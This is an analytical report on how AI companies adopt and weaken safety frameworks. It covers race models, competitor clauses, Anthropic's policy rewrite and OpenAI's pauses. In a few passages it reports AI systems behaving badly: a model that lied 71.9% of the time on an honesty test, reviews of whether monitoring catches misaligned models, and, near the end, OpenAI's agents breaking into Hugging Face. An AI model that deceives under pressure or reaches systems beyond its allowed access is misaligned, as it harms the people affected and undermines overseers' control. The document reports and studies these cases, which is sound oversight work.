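This study supports the prediction better than the others do. The three earliest adopters have the best grades for testing, the two later adopters have lower grades, and the companies without a framework all fail. However, the same seven experts graded both columns, so a good impression of a company's framework may have raised its grade for testing. They also had less information about xAI, which did not answer the survey.

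The date of adoption explains little by itself. Meta and xAI started within weeks of each other, but their rankings later moved in opposite directions. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that xAI ranked fourth in the previous edition of the index and Meta sixth. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to the decision to release a model. This closely resembles decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it.

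xAI scored slightly higher on risk assessment than all four companies without a framework. Even a weak framework like xAI's may therefore be associated with a little more testing, though xAI might have run the same tests without it. Z.ai and Alibaba got better overall grades than xAI despite having no framework, mainly because they did better in other areas, such as current harms.

### Disputed releases

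A release can test a framework better than a score can, because the company has a finished product and a reason to hurry. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the group's work.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for writing code. Gallagher finds this unconvincing, since a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on a user's behalf. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI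 had released Grok 4 a month earlier without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

Google's dispute was about missing documentation. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. Google later said it had also run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

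The higher score alone doesn't prove this, because a model can do much better on puzzles when it has more time to reason. The timing of the next release is more suspicious. If Google did run the extra tests, it kept the more important part of its promise and failed only to publish the documentation. The documentation still matters, because without it outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had run the tests.

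In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that reaching this level should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability, so on its reading a model could need the safeguards without OpenAI being able to tell.

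The prediction about late adopters doesn't fit these disputes well, since xAI adopted late but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted early. Watchdogs probably watch famous companies more closely, so the small number of complaints about Naver or Cohere is weak evidence of how well they comply.

### When critics have a text to cite

Even an empty promise can constrain a company later. Without the 50% limit in xAI's framework, Gallagher would have had no rule to accuse the company of breaking. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit probably influenced xAI's work on that model, whether the company made it more honest or tuned it until it narrowly passed the test.

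Published scores can have a similar effect. Between the first two rounds of the transparency index, every company included in both disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. But in 2025 scores fell and companies withdrew some disclosures, which suggests that the pressure from published scores needs renewing.

Critics can use a clear text against a company, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one. xAI's limit caused trouble because it was a number. Gallagher reports that when California was about to require companies to publish frameworks and follow them, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document for that purpose and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has defended this arrangement as necessary for flexibility. So a framework is more likely to become a constraint if the company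 cannot easily replace it with a weaker one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The scoring studies all judge companies from outside, but METR has had a closer view of Anthropic, the pioneer. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued at length that catastrophe from misaligned models was unlikely. It said that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It added that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that remained possible.

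METR's reviewers concluded in October that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but that its argument was weak (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' still limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

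The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, which makes the criticism in it more credible. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

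Anthropic did the work, published it and showed it to critics, so this isn't decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The organisational scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) describe a different gap, in which an organisation carries out a practice faithfully but the practice doesn't achieve its purpose. A risk report is supposed to give warning. If Anthropic's methods would have produced the same reassuring answer had the risk been higher, that answer is weak evidence of safety, however much work went into it.

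There is also good evidence that Anthropic takes the practice seriously. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists embarrassing admissions in the August report, including that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company writing only for appearances would probably have left that out. Amodei also points to commercially costly safeguards against biological weapons, and Mowshowitz accepts that the company has made substantial sacrifices. Even if Anthropic is sincere about its risk reports, it may not know how to make them reliable.

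METR's reviews can't show whether late adopters do worse, because there is no comparable inside review of a company such as xAI or Cohere. But they suggest that a practice may not work even when a company adopts it early and has a real need for it.

Pioneers with powerful models may even be more tempted than late adopters to apply their policies loosely. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a slowdown while rivals kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. A late adopter with a weaker model can follow its framework fully without facing that pressure.

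## Resistance: why a competitor's reasons differ from a traditionalist's

Anthropic had written its policy itself and wanted it to succeed, so the pressure that Karnofsky described there had little to do with habit. The staged account does not easily explain this kind of pressure, because it assumes that people's opposition to a new practice fades with time.

### Churchmen, weavers and manufacturers

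Mother's Service Society attributes resistance to "the conservative element in society" and says the strength of that resistance depends on people's awareness and their willingness to accept rapid change. The clearest example is Galileo, whose telescope churchmen supposedly condemned as an instrument of the devil because it seemed so unusual. But Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed most of his observations in 1611, about a year after he published them. This fits the theory well enough, since the astronomers had doubts but changed their minds after looking through a telescope.

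Natarajan, in *Principles of Social Development*, adds institutions and "centers of power" to the list of obstacles. He describes them all as inertia, and says that breaking it may require a famine, a war or a new discovery.

John Kay's flying shuttle is a worse fit. The weavers of Colchester petitioned the king against it in September 1733, within months of Kay's patent. They had seen at once that it threatened their jobs, because it let one weaver do the work of two on a broad loom.

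According to EBSCO's *John Kay*, the manufacturers, who competed with one another, liked Kay's shuttle but resisted paying for it. They formed a syndicate called the Shuttle Club, which covered the legal costs of any member Kay sued for using his design without a licence. Kay suffered violence in England, but he left for France mainly because he could not collect his royalties.

Competition sped up imitation of the shuttle because manufacturers who used it made more cloth per worker. A company that refuses a safety practice because it fears its rivals is in the manufacturers' position, but its reason for refusing is like the weavers'.

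| | Conservative resistance | Competitive resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who resists | People with habits or standing tied to the old way | Firms in the same market, including some that approve of the practice, and sometimes the pioneer itself |
| Why | They doubt that the practice works, or it offends them | They would lose time, customers or staff to rivals that did without it |
| When | Mostly early, while the practice has few users | Whenever the practice begins to cost something, which may be years after a firm adopts it |
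| What ends it | Seeing the practice succeed, or a shock from outside | A change in the costs, for example because rivals adopt too, customers pay for it or a law binds everyone |

The last row matters most for the theory, in which success wins people over. India's new wheat and rice required heavy spending on seed, fertiliser and pesticide, and Cleveland and Jacobs credit the demonstration plots with showing farmers that profits would be many times higher. Suppose the plots had instead shown that the new wheat protected the whole district from a blight but earned its grower less than the old wheat. Farmers would have believed the result, but many would have waited for their neighbours to plant the new wheat.

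### Five firms and one safety practice

The difference is clearer in a small model where five similar firms each decide whether to adopt a safety practice. A firm that adopts it gets a private gain v, such as fewer lawsuits. Each adoption also reduces a risk that all five share, which gives every firm, including the adopter, a benefit b. An adopter gives up c, which includes any ground lost to rivals. A firm will adopt alone if v + b exceeds c.

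If v is 1, b is 2 and c is 6, a firm that adopts alone gets 1 + 2 − 6 = −3. If all five firms adopt, each gets 1 + (5 × 2) − 6 = 5. But a firm that holds out while the other four adopt gets 4 × 2 = 8, because it benefits from the lower risk without incurring c.

| Rivals that have adopted | Payoff if the firm adopts | Payoff if it holds out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
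| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

Adopting leaves the firm 3 worse off in every row, no matter how many rivals have already adopted, so imitation never starts. A demonstration wouldn't help, because every firm already knows that the practice works and that all five would be better off if they all adopted it.

If v rises to 5, a firm that adopts alone gains 5 + 2 − 6 = 1, so adopting is worthwhile whatever the others do. If the firms already know this, they don't need a pioneer. If they wrongly believe that v is only 1, they learn otherwise from a pioneer's success and follow. This is ordinary imitation, as happened with the New Delhi photocopy shops and probably the wells at Ramapuram.

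Evidence about the danger can also change a firm's mind by raising its estimate of b, though the estimate may have to rise a long way. With v at 1 and c at 6, the five firms are better off adopting together once b exceeds 1, but no firm will adopt alone until b exceeds 5. When b is between 1 and 5, the firms can agree about the danger and still not adopt the practice.

### If the cost falls when rivals adopt

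Part of c is the direct expense of testers, computing time and filters. The rest is the competitive disadvantage against firms that skip the practice, which might disappear if every firm adopted it. Suppose c falls from 6 to 2 once all of a firm's rivals have adopted. The last firm to decide then gets 1 + 10 − 2 = 9 by adopting and 8 by holding out, a gain of 1 from adopting.

A conditional promise can now work. Each firm promises to adopt if the other four do, so it loses nothing if they refuse, and once all five have adopted, none has a reason to leave. But this works only if all five take part. If one firm stays out and the other four adopt, each of the four gets 1 + 8 − 6 = 3 but could get 6 by dropping out as well.

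Without a binding promise, a firm needs to be very confident that its rivals will adopt the practice too. If it adopts, it gains 1 if all four rivals also adopt and loses 3 if any of them doesn't, so adopting is worthwhile only if it believes the chance of all four adopting is above 75%. If the four decide independently, it has to be about 93% sure of each one.

The assumption that the cost falls may be wrong. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a game in which two teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost money and slow a team down. If the market is worth 10 a round, precautions cost 1, and a careless team moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, then two careful teams get 4 each and two careless teams get 5 each. If only one is careful, it gets 3 and the careless one gets 6. A team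 therefore gains 2 a round by dropping its precautions, whether its rival is careful or careless, so a rival's caution doesn't lower the cost of its own. The paper's remedy is to let teams commit to safety in advance and to punish those that break their commitments. With these numbers, and leaving aside the risk of disaster, the penalty would have to exceed 2 a round.

Experiments offer some evidence on whether people care more about keeping up than getting ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game designed by Domingos and Han. In each round, two players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them forward 1 step and costs money, and Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps and increases their own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*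 (2026) found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, and that players responded to their opponent's previous move.

This gives some support to the idea that caution is less of a disadvantage when rivals are cautious too, since a player who isn't behind has less reason to gamble. It also suggests that carelessness spreads by example. *To regulate or not* (2019) included this possibility in an earlier model, in which safe players may turn unsafe once they see others getting ahead. But laboratory players have no investors to answer to, and in Domingos and Han's game unsafe players endanger only themselves.

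### How close rivals make safety expensive

The five-firm model simply assumes that safety puts a firm at a disadvantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how a race creates that disadvantage. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

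Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that one team trims its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made disaster more likely. It stops trimming when the gain and the loss balance, at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises when skill counts for more than cutting corners. With μ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

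| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, divided by e. A team that is far ahead can therefore be careful without losing its lead, while a close rival makes that too risky. If AI companies behave like this, a company's resistance to safety practices should fall as its lead grows. There is no reason to expect the same of a traditionalist.

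The last two columns complicate the case for safety practices that involve disclosure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, and rivals can learn something about how good an AI system is from the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation. But the model does not include agreements between teams. Firms that want to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what the others are doing, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports, in its summary of recent racing models, that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Ideally a firm would disclose its precautions without disclosing its progress, but an evaluation report tends to reveal both.

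### What would make cooperation rational

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they looked for ways out of the race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that a company that speeds up by spending less on safety pushes its rivals down the ranking and gives them a reason to do the same. The companies can end up in much the same order as before, with more dangerous products. They add that firms can cooperate on safety without ending competition, by keeping a common standard of care and competing on everything else.

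They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to a number in the version of the five-firm model where the cost falls to 2.

| Factor | In the five-firm model | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The 75% chance a firm needs that all four rivals will adopt | Evidence that rivals keep their promises |
| Shared upside | 9 for each firm if all adopt | Customers who pay more for safer models |
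| Low exposure | −3 for adopting alone | Somebody who covers the first adopter's loss |
| Low advantage | 8 for a lone holdout | A fine, or liability for harm |
| Shared downside | 0 for each firm if none adopts | Better evidence of how bad an accident would be |

Mother's Service Society reduced the small farmer's exposure by bearing the risk of the well. If someone covered 2 of the 3 units that a lone adopter loses, a firm would need to think it more than 50% likely that all four rivals would follow, instead of 75%. A competitor clause also limits exposure by letting a firm back out, but its rivals then have less reason to trust it.

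Askell and colleagues qualify their main assumption that being first is valuable. Late entrants in many industries do better than the firms they follow, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies compete repeatedly to stay ahead. That favours cooperation, since a firm can respond to a broken promise in the next round. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, which is probably too pessimistic for companies that release several models a year. Their assumption would be more realistic if one company expected to gain a lead that no rival could close.

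Firms might also slow down out of self-interest, without promises or laws. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can pause, race or choose any speed in between. In a disaster, both would lose all their future profits. When the firms are equally advanced, under some conditions both pause if their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but race if it is far beyond. A likely reason is that each further step adds no more danger than the one before, so firms that have already gone far reduce the danger less by stopping. Under other conditions, the only possible outcome is that both race forever, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Restraint that depends on fear alone would therefore work best early, when there is the least evidence of danger.

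*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three reasons why a firm races: it wants profits sooner, it ignores the danger its speed imposes on others, and it wants to beat its rivals. An agreement among all the firms could address the rivalry and the danger they impose on one another, but it would not address their impatience or the harm to people outside the industry.

### Which practices should spread

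If these models are roughly right, a practice should spread easily when the firm that adopts it benefits from it and loses little if rivals don't follow. Nobody has measured v, b and c for AI companies, so the ranking below is only a judgement.

| Practice | Gain to the adopter alone | Cost if rivals don't follow | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a new model can do | High, because it helps to sell the model | Low | Fast |
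| Protecting weights from ordinary thieves | High, because the weights are the firm's main asset | Moderate | Fast, though outsiders may not see it |
| Filtering out help with weapons | Some, because it avoids scandal and lawsuits | Low to moderate | Once a firm's own tests show a danger |
| Publishing a safety framework | Some, because it pleases governments | Low while the thresholds are far off | Fast when officials ask |
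| Letting outsiders publish criticism | Uncertain | Moderate | Slow, or in step with a close rival |
| Holding back a finished model | Little | High, especially with a rival close behind | Stalls without a law or a binding agreement |

The ranking agrees with several events already described. All 16 companies that made promises to the White House reported their models' abilities, and rivals did not copy OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. But anyone who draws up the ranking now knows how those cases ended, which is the same fault that makes preparedness useless as an explanation. Unlike preparedness, some costs can be estimated beforehand, such as the weeks of delay a test requires or the sales a filter would block. If a company with a close rival held back a profitable AI model for months, with no law or agreement behind it and no obvious gain in reputation, the pioneer-and-imitation model would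 have failed.

Safety frameworks appear in two rows because publishing one is cheap, but it contains a promise to do the most expensive thing on the list. A firm may therefore adopt a framework without resistance and start to resist it years later, when a model approaches a threshold. No version of the staged account covers a pioneer's resistance to its own practice.

### Staff and reputation

People within a firm can have different motives. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true. The people who run and work in AI companies care how their products affect others. Both kinds of resistance can also occur in the same firm. An engineer who finds safety tests tedious may change his mind when one catches a serious fault. The manager responsible for the launch date may resist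 the tests because they take time, even if he has always been convinced of their value.

Staff can raise v, because skilled researchers are scarce and some prefer to work for a careful company. Customers can raise it too, by avoiding products they think unsafe. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers know enough to do this reliably, since even experts struggle to say how safe a complex model is. Researchers can judge this better, so recruitment may be the stronger pressure.

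How much reputation helps depends on whether it rewards the best firm or punishes the worst. Suppose being the only careful company is worth 5, because it attracts the best applicants, while a second careful company gains only 1. With b at 2 and c at 6, the pioneer adopts and gains 1 overall, but each follower would lose 3, so nobody follows. Jacobs and colleagues observed that people sometimes admire a pioneer without copying him, and this is one way that could happen among firms.

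Now suppose there is no reward for being first, but the last firm without the practice loses 4 in reputation. Holding out is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 and joining is worth 5, so the last firm joins. The large developers' middling ranks in the transparency index offer a little support for this version. The reputational penalty can bring in the last firm, but it can't start a practice, and it is weaker when several firms hold out together, as eight of the Seoul signatories did.

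### When the pioneer wants a law

A pioneer that has already paid for a safety practice may ask the government to make it compulsory, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Rivals then have to pay for the practice too, and small firms are hit hardest. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one earning $100 million.

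*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists safety standards among the barriers that AI companies might lobby for to keep new competitors out. It notes that Sam Altman worried that other developers might not match OpenAI's safety standards and argued that regulation should impose them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which considers requiring government approval for frontier models, acknowledges that this could concentrate development in large companies, partly through their lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accuses technology firms of turning public fears into "private moats".

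A request for regulation is poor evidence of a bad motive, though it is reasonable to suspect one. In the original five-firm model, where the cost stays at 6, a law that made every firm adopt would raise each firm's payoff from 0 to 5. A company that cared only about the shared risk would ask for the same law as one that wanted to hurt its rivals. In 2018, Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition that would also bind Microsoft. Askell and colleagues' explanation is that safeguards against misuse may not pay for themselves unless someone requires them.

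The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of a company's motives than the fact that it asked for one. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put the duties on companies that build products with general-purpose models rather than on those that make the models, which is hard to explain except as self-interest. California's requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to large frontier developers, so it does little to keep small firms out. It could still favour a large firm that already had a framework over one that didn't.

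Suspicion of the pioneer is another form of competitive resistance. A firm may refuse a voluntary practice it could easily afford because it expects the practice to become law in a form that suits the pioneer. Voluntary frameworks did become a legal requirement in California, so the fear has some basis, though it is also a convenient excuse for a firm that doesn't want to pay for the practice. The more customers and official praise a pioneer wins with its safety practice, the more its rivals will suspect that winning them was the purpose. A proposal from a body with nothing to sell should meet less suspicion, but ARC Evals, which came close to being such a body, had personal ties to two of the companies it hoped to guide.

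## Resistance in the record: conditional promises, retreats and pauses

Companies rarely admit to rejecting a safety practice for fear of their rivals. Safety frameworks are an exception, because several contain competitor clauses. These clauses are evidence of competitive resistance from companies that had already adopted the practice or were adopting it.

### Six competitor clauses

Anthropic's competitor clause of September 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its clause to cover any rival that passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. By April 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had clauses too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of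 AI (GovAI), compared the wording in six frameworks.

| Company and date | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI has confirmed that another developer has a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards against that danger | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
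| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security have much the same abilities | Adjust the security of its weights | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's particular model | Treat the model as below the critical threshold | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including models with downloadable weights, already give similar help | Count this when it rates the model's risk | None |
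| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Treat the model as below the threshold | None |

Amazon's clause is the most doubtful case, because its only example of an existing tool is internet search and the clause may not cover rivals' models.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have to admit that they were relaxing their safeguards, but Meta would not. If Meta and a rival each had a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon, the terrorist could carry out the attack without Meta's model by using the rival's, so Meta's model would not meet the critical threshold. If the rival used the same definition, its model wouldn't meet the threshold either. The wording permits this result, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

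The clauses spread in the order that imitation would predict, with Anthropic first. The Seoul commitments did not require them, so the deadline can't explain them. OpenAI's clause is similar enough in structure to Anthropic's that OpenAI probably had it in mind. The other four differ too much in wording to be copies. The companies may simply have shared a worry about less careful rivals, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model with downloadable weights in January 2025.

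In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but still argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry applies them.

### What a firm would need to know about a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that one company's caution achieves little if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available. To make this argument honestly, a company would have to know that the rival's model had passed the threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it was still determining whether the model needed them. It would know less about a rival's model, perhaps only what the rival had published, and the rival may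 exaggerate its results or use tests that aren't comparable.

The company would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who can only prompt the model will not see all of them. Different methods may also work equally well. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably cannot judge a competitor's.

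Finally, it would have to show that relaxing its safeguards would not make the world meaningfully more dangerous. For a weapon, it would have to show that a terrorist would know about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. The argument works even less well for accidents. If one model gives harmful health advice, a second such model harms more people because it has its own users.

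Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster through loss of control, and point out that a second such model could double the chance. If six companies each accepted a 1% risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, even though each company had added only a little to it.

A company that overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will conclude that it may relax its own. It also benefits from that conclusion, since safeguards cost money and take time. None of the six companies gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it was a factor.

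They also warn that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly guards against this. If two companies made and kept that promise, neither could use its rival as a reason to become less protective than that rival. But a third company without a framework could still give both a reason to relax their safeguards.

A court might not accept the excuse that a rival was just as careless. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

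### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, removing language that called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That language implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund compared the two versions.

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
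|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop training and release if safeguards were inadequate | No such promise |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Tiers for two levels beyond current models, though the higher ones were never clearly defined | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
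| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least the same protections, whatever rivals do |
| Models that automate AI research | One threshold at the work of a junior researcher, another at a dramatic speed-up of progress | Only the second, defined as two years of progress in one at the pace of 2018–2024 |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | An account of the model's abilities and of how Anthropic monitors it |

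Anthropic kept the officer who oversees the policy, the channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and the yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. Besides regular risk reports, it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but does not treat them as binding.

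The rewrite also reversed Anthropic's default. Previously Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the conditional promise that could work in the five-firm model, but it is vaguer. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the industry recommendations, so a rival that adopted them could not be sure that Anthropic would follow.

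Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, must now approve the risk report if the company goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky. This made the competitor clause harder to use quietly, although Anthropic had fewer commitments left to relax.

Competition was only one of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models also exist by the time such trials end. Without clear evidence, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and American politics had turned against regulation.

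Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Its example was SL5, the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which RAND considers "currently not possible". But the commitment that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was SL4, the level below, so the example does not show that Anthropic was unable to meet the standard it gave up. Cost may have mattered more than impossibility, since Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost and doubted that this would remain true at higher levels.

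### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. He mainly argued that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky stressed how much work the existing protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. He acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new version.

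Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund agree that many readers had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them, but they point out that it was always conditional, because a footnote contained an escape clause.

That defence works better for the later versions than for the first. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Anthropic could use the escape clause only in the face of an imminent global catastrophe and only with governments involved, so ordinary competition did not qualify. Readers in 2023 had good reason to think that Anthropic would stop if it had to, even if its rivals carried on, which is close to the promise the critics accuse it of breaking. Readers had much less reason to think so after October 2024.

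Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite and later became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They valued the new reports and the roadmap, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

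They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The old promise had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have warned the world more effectively than a worrying paragraph in a risk report. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its roadmap. They argued that if solving the problem required collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

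The argument for dropping the promise depends on the belief that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. It is better for a company to admit it won't keep a promise than to pretend it will, but a promise can also make the company more likely to act. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect, because it developed its filters against biological weapons in order to comply.

### Did other companies weaken their frameworks?

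Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The best-documented case since then is OpenAI's, and it doesn't support this fear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. But OpenAI planned to extend its safeguards to more of the training process. By November it required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

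OpenAI made its framework more flexible in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so companies had begun to make their promises conditional while Anthropic still had its pause commitment. They probably did so for similar reasons, although OpenAI may have borrowed the form of the clause.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI then paused development, which Anthropic had stopped promising to do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its framework committed it to pause development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

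On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had also stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet. It restarted these jobs one at a time as it moved them to more secure systems.

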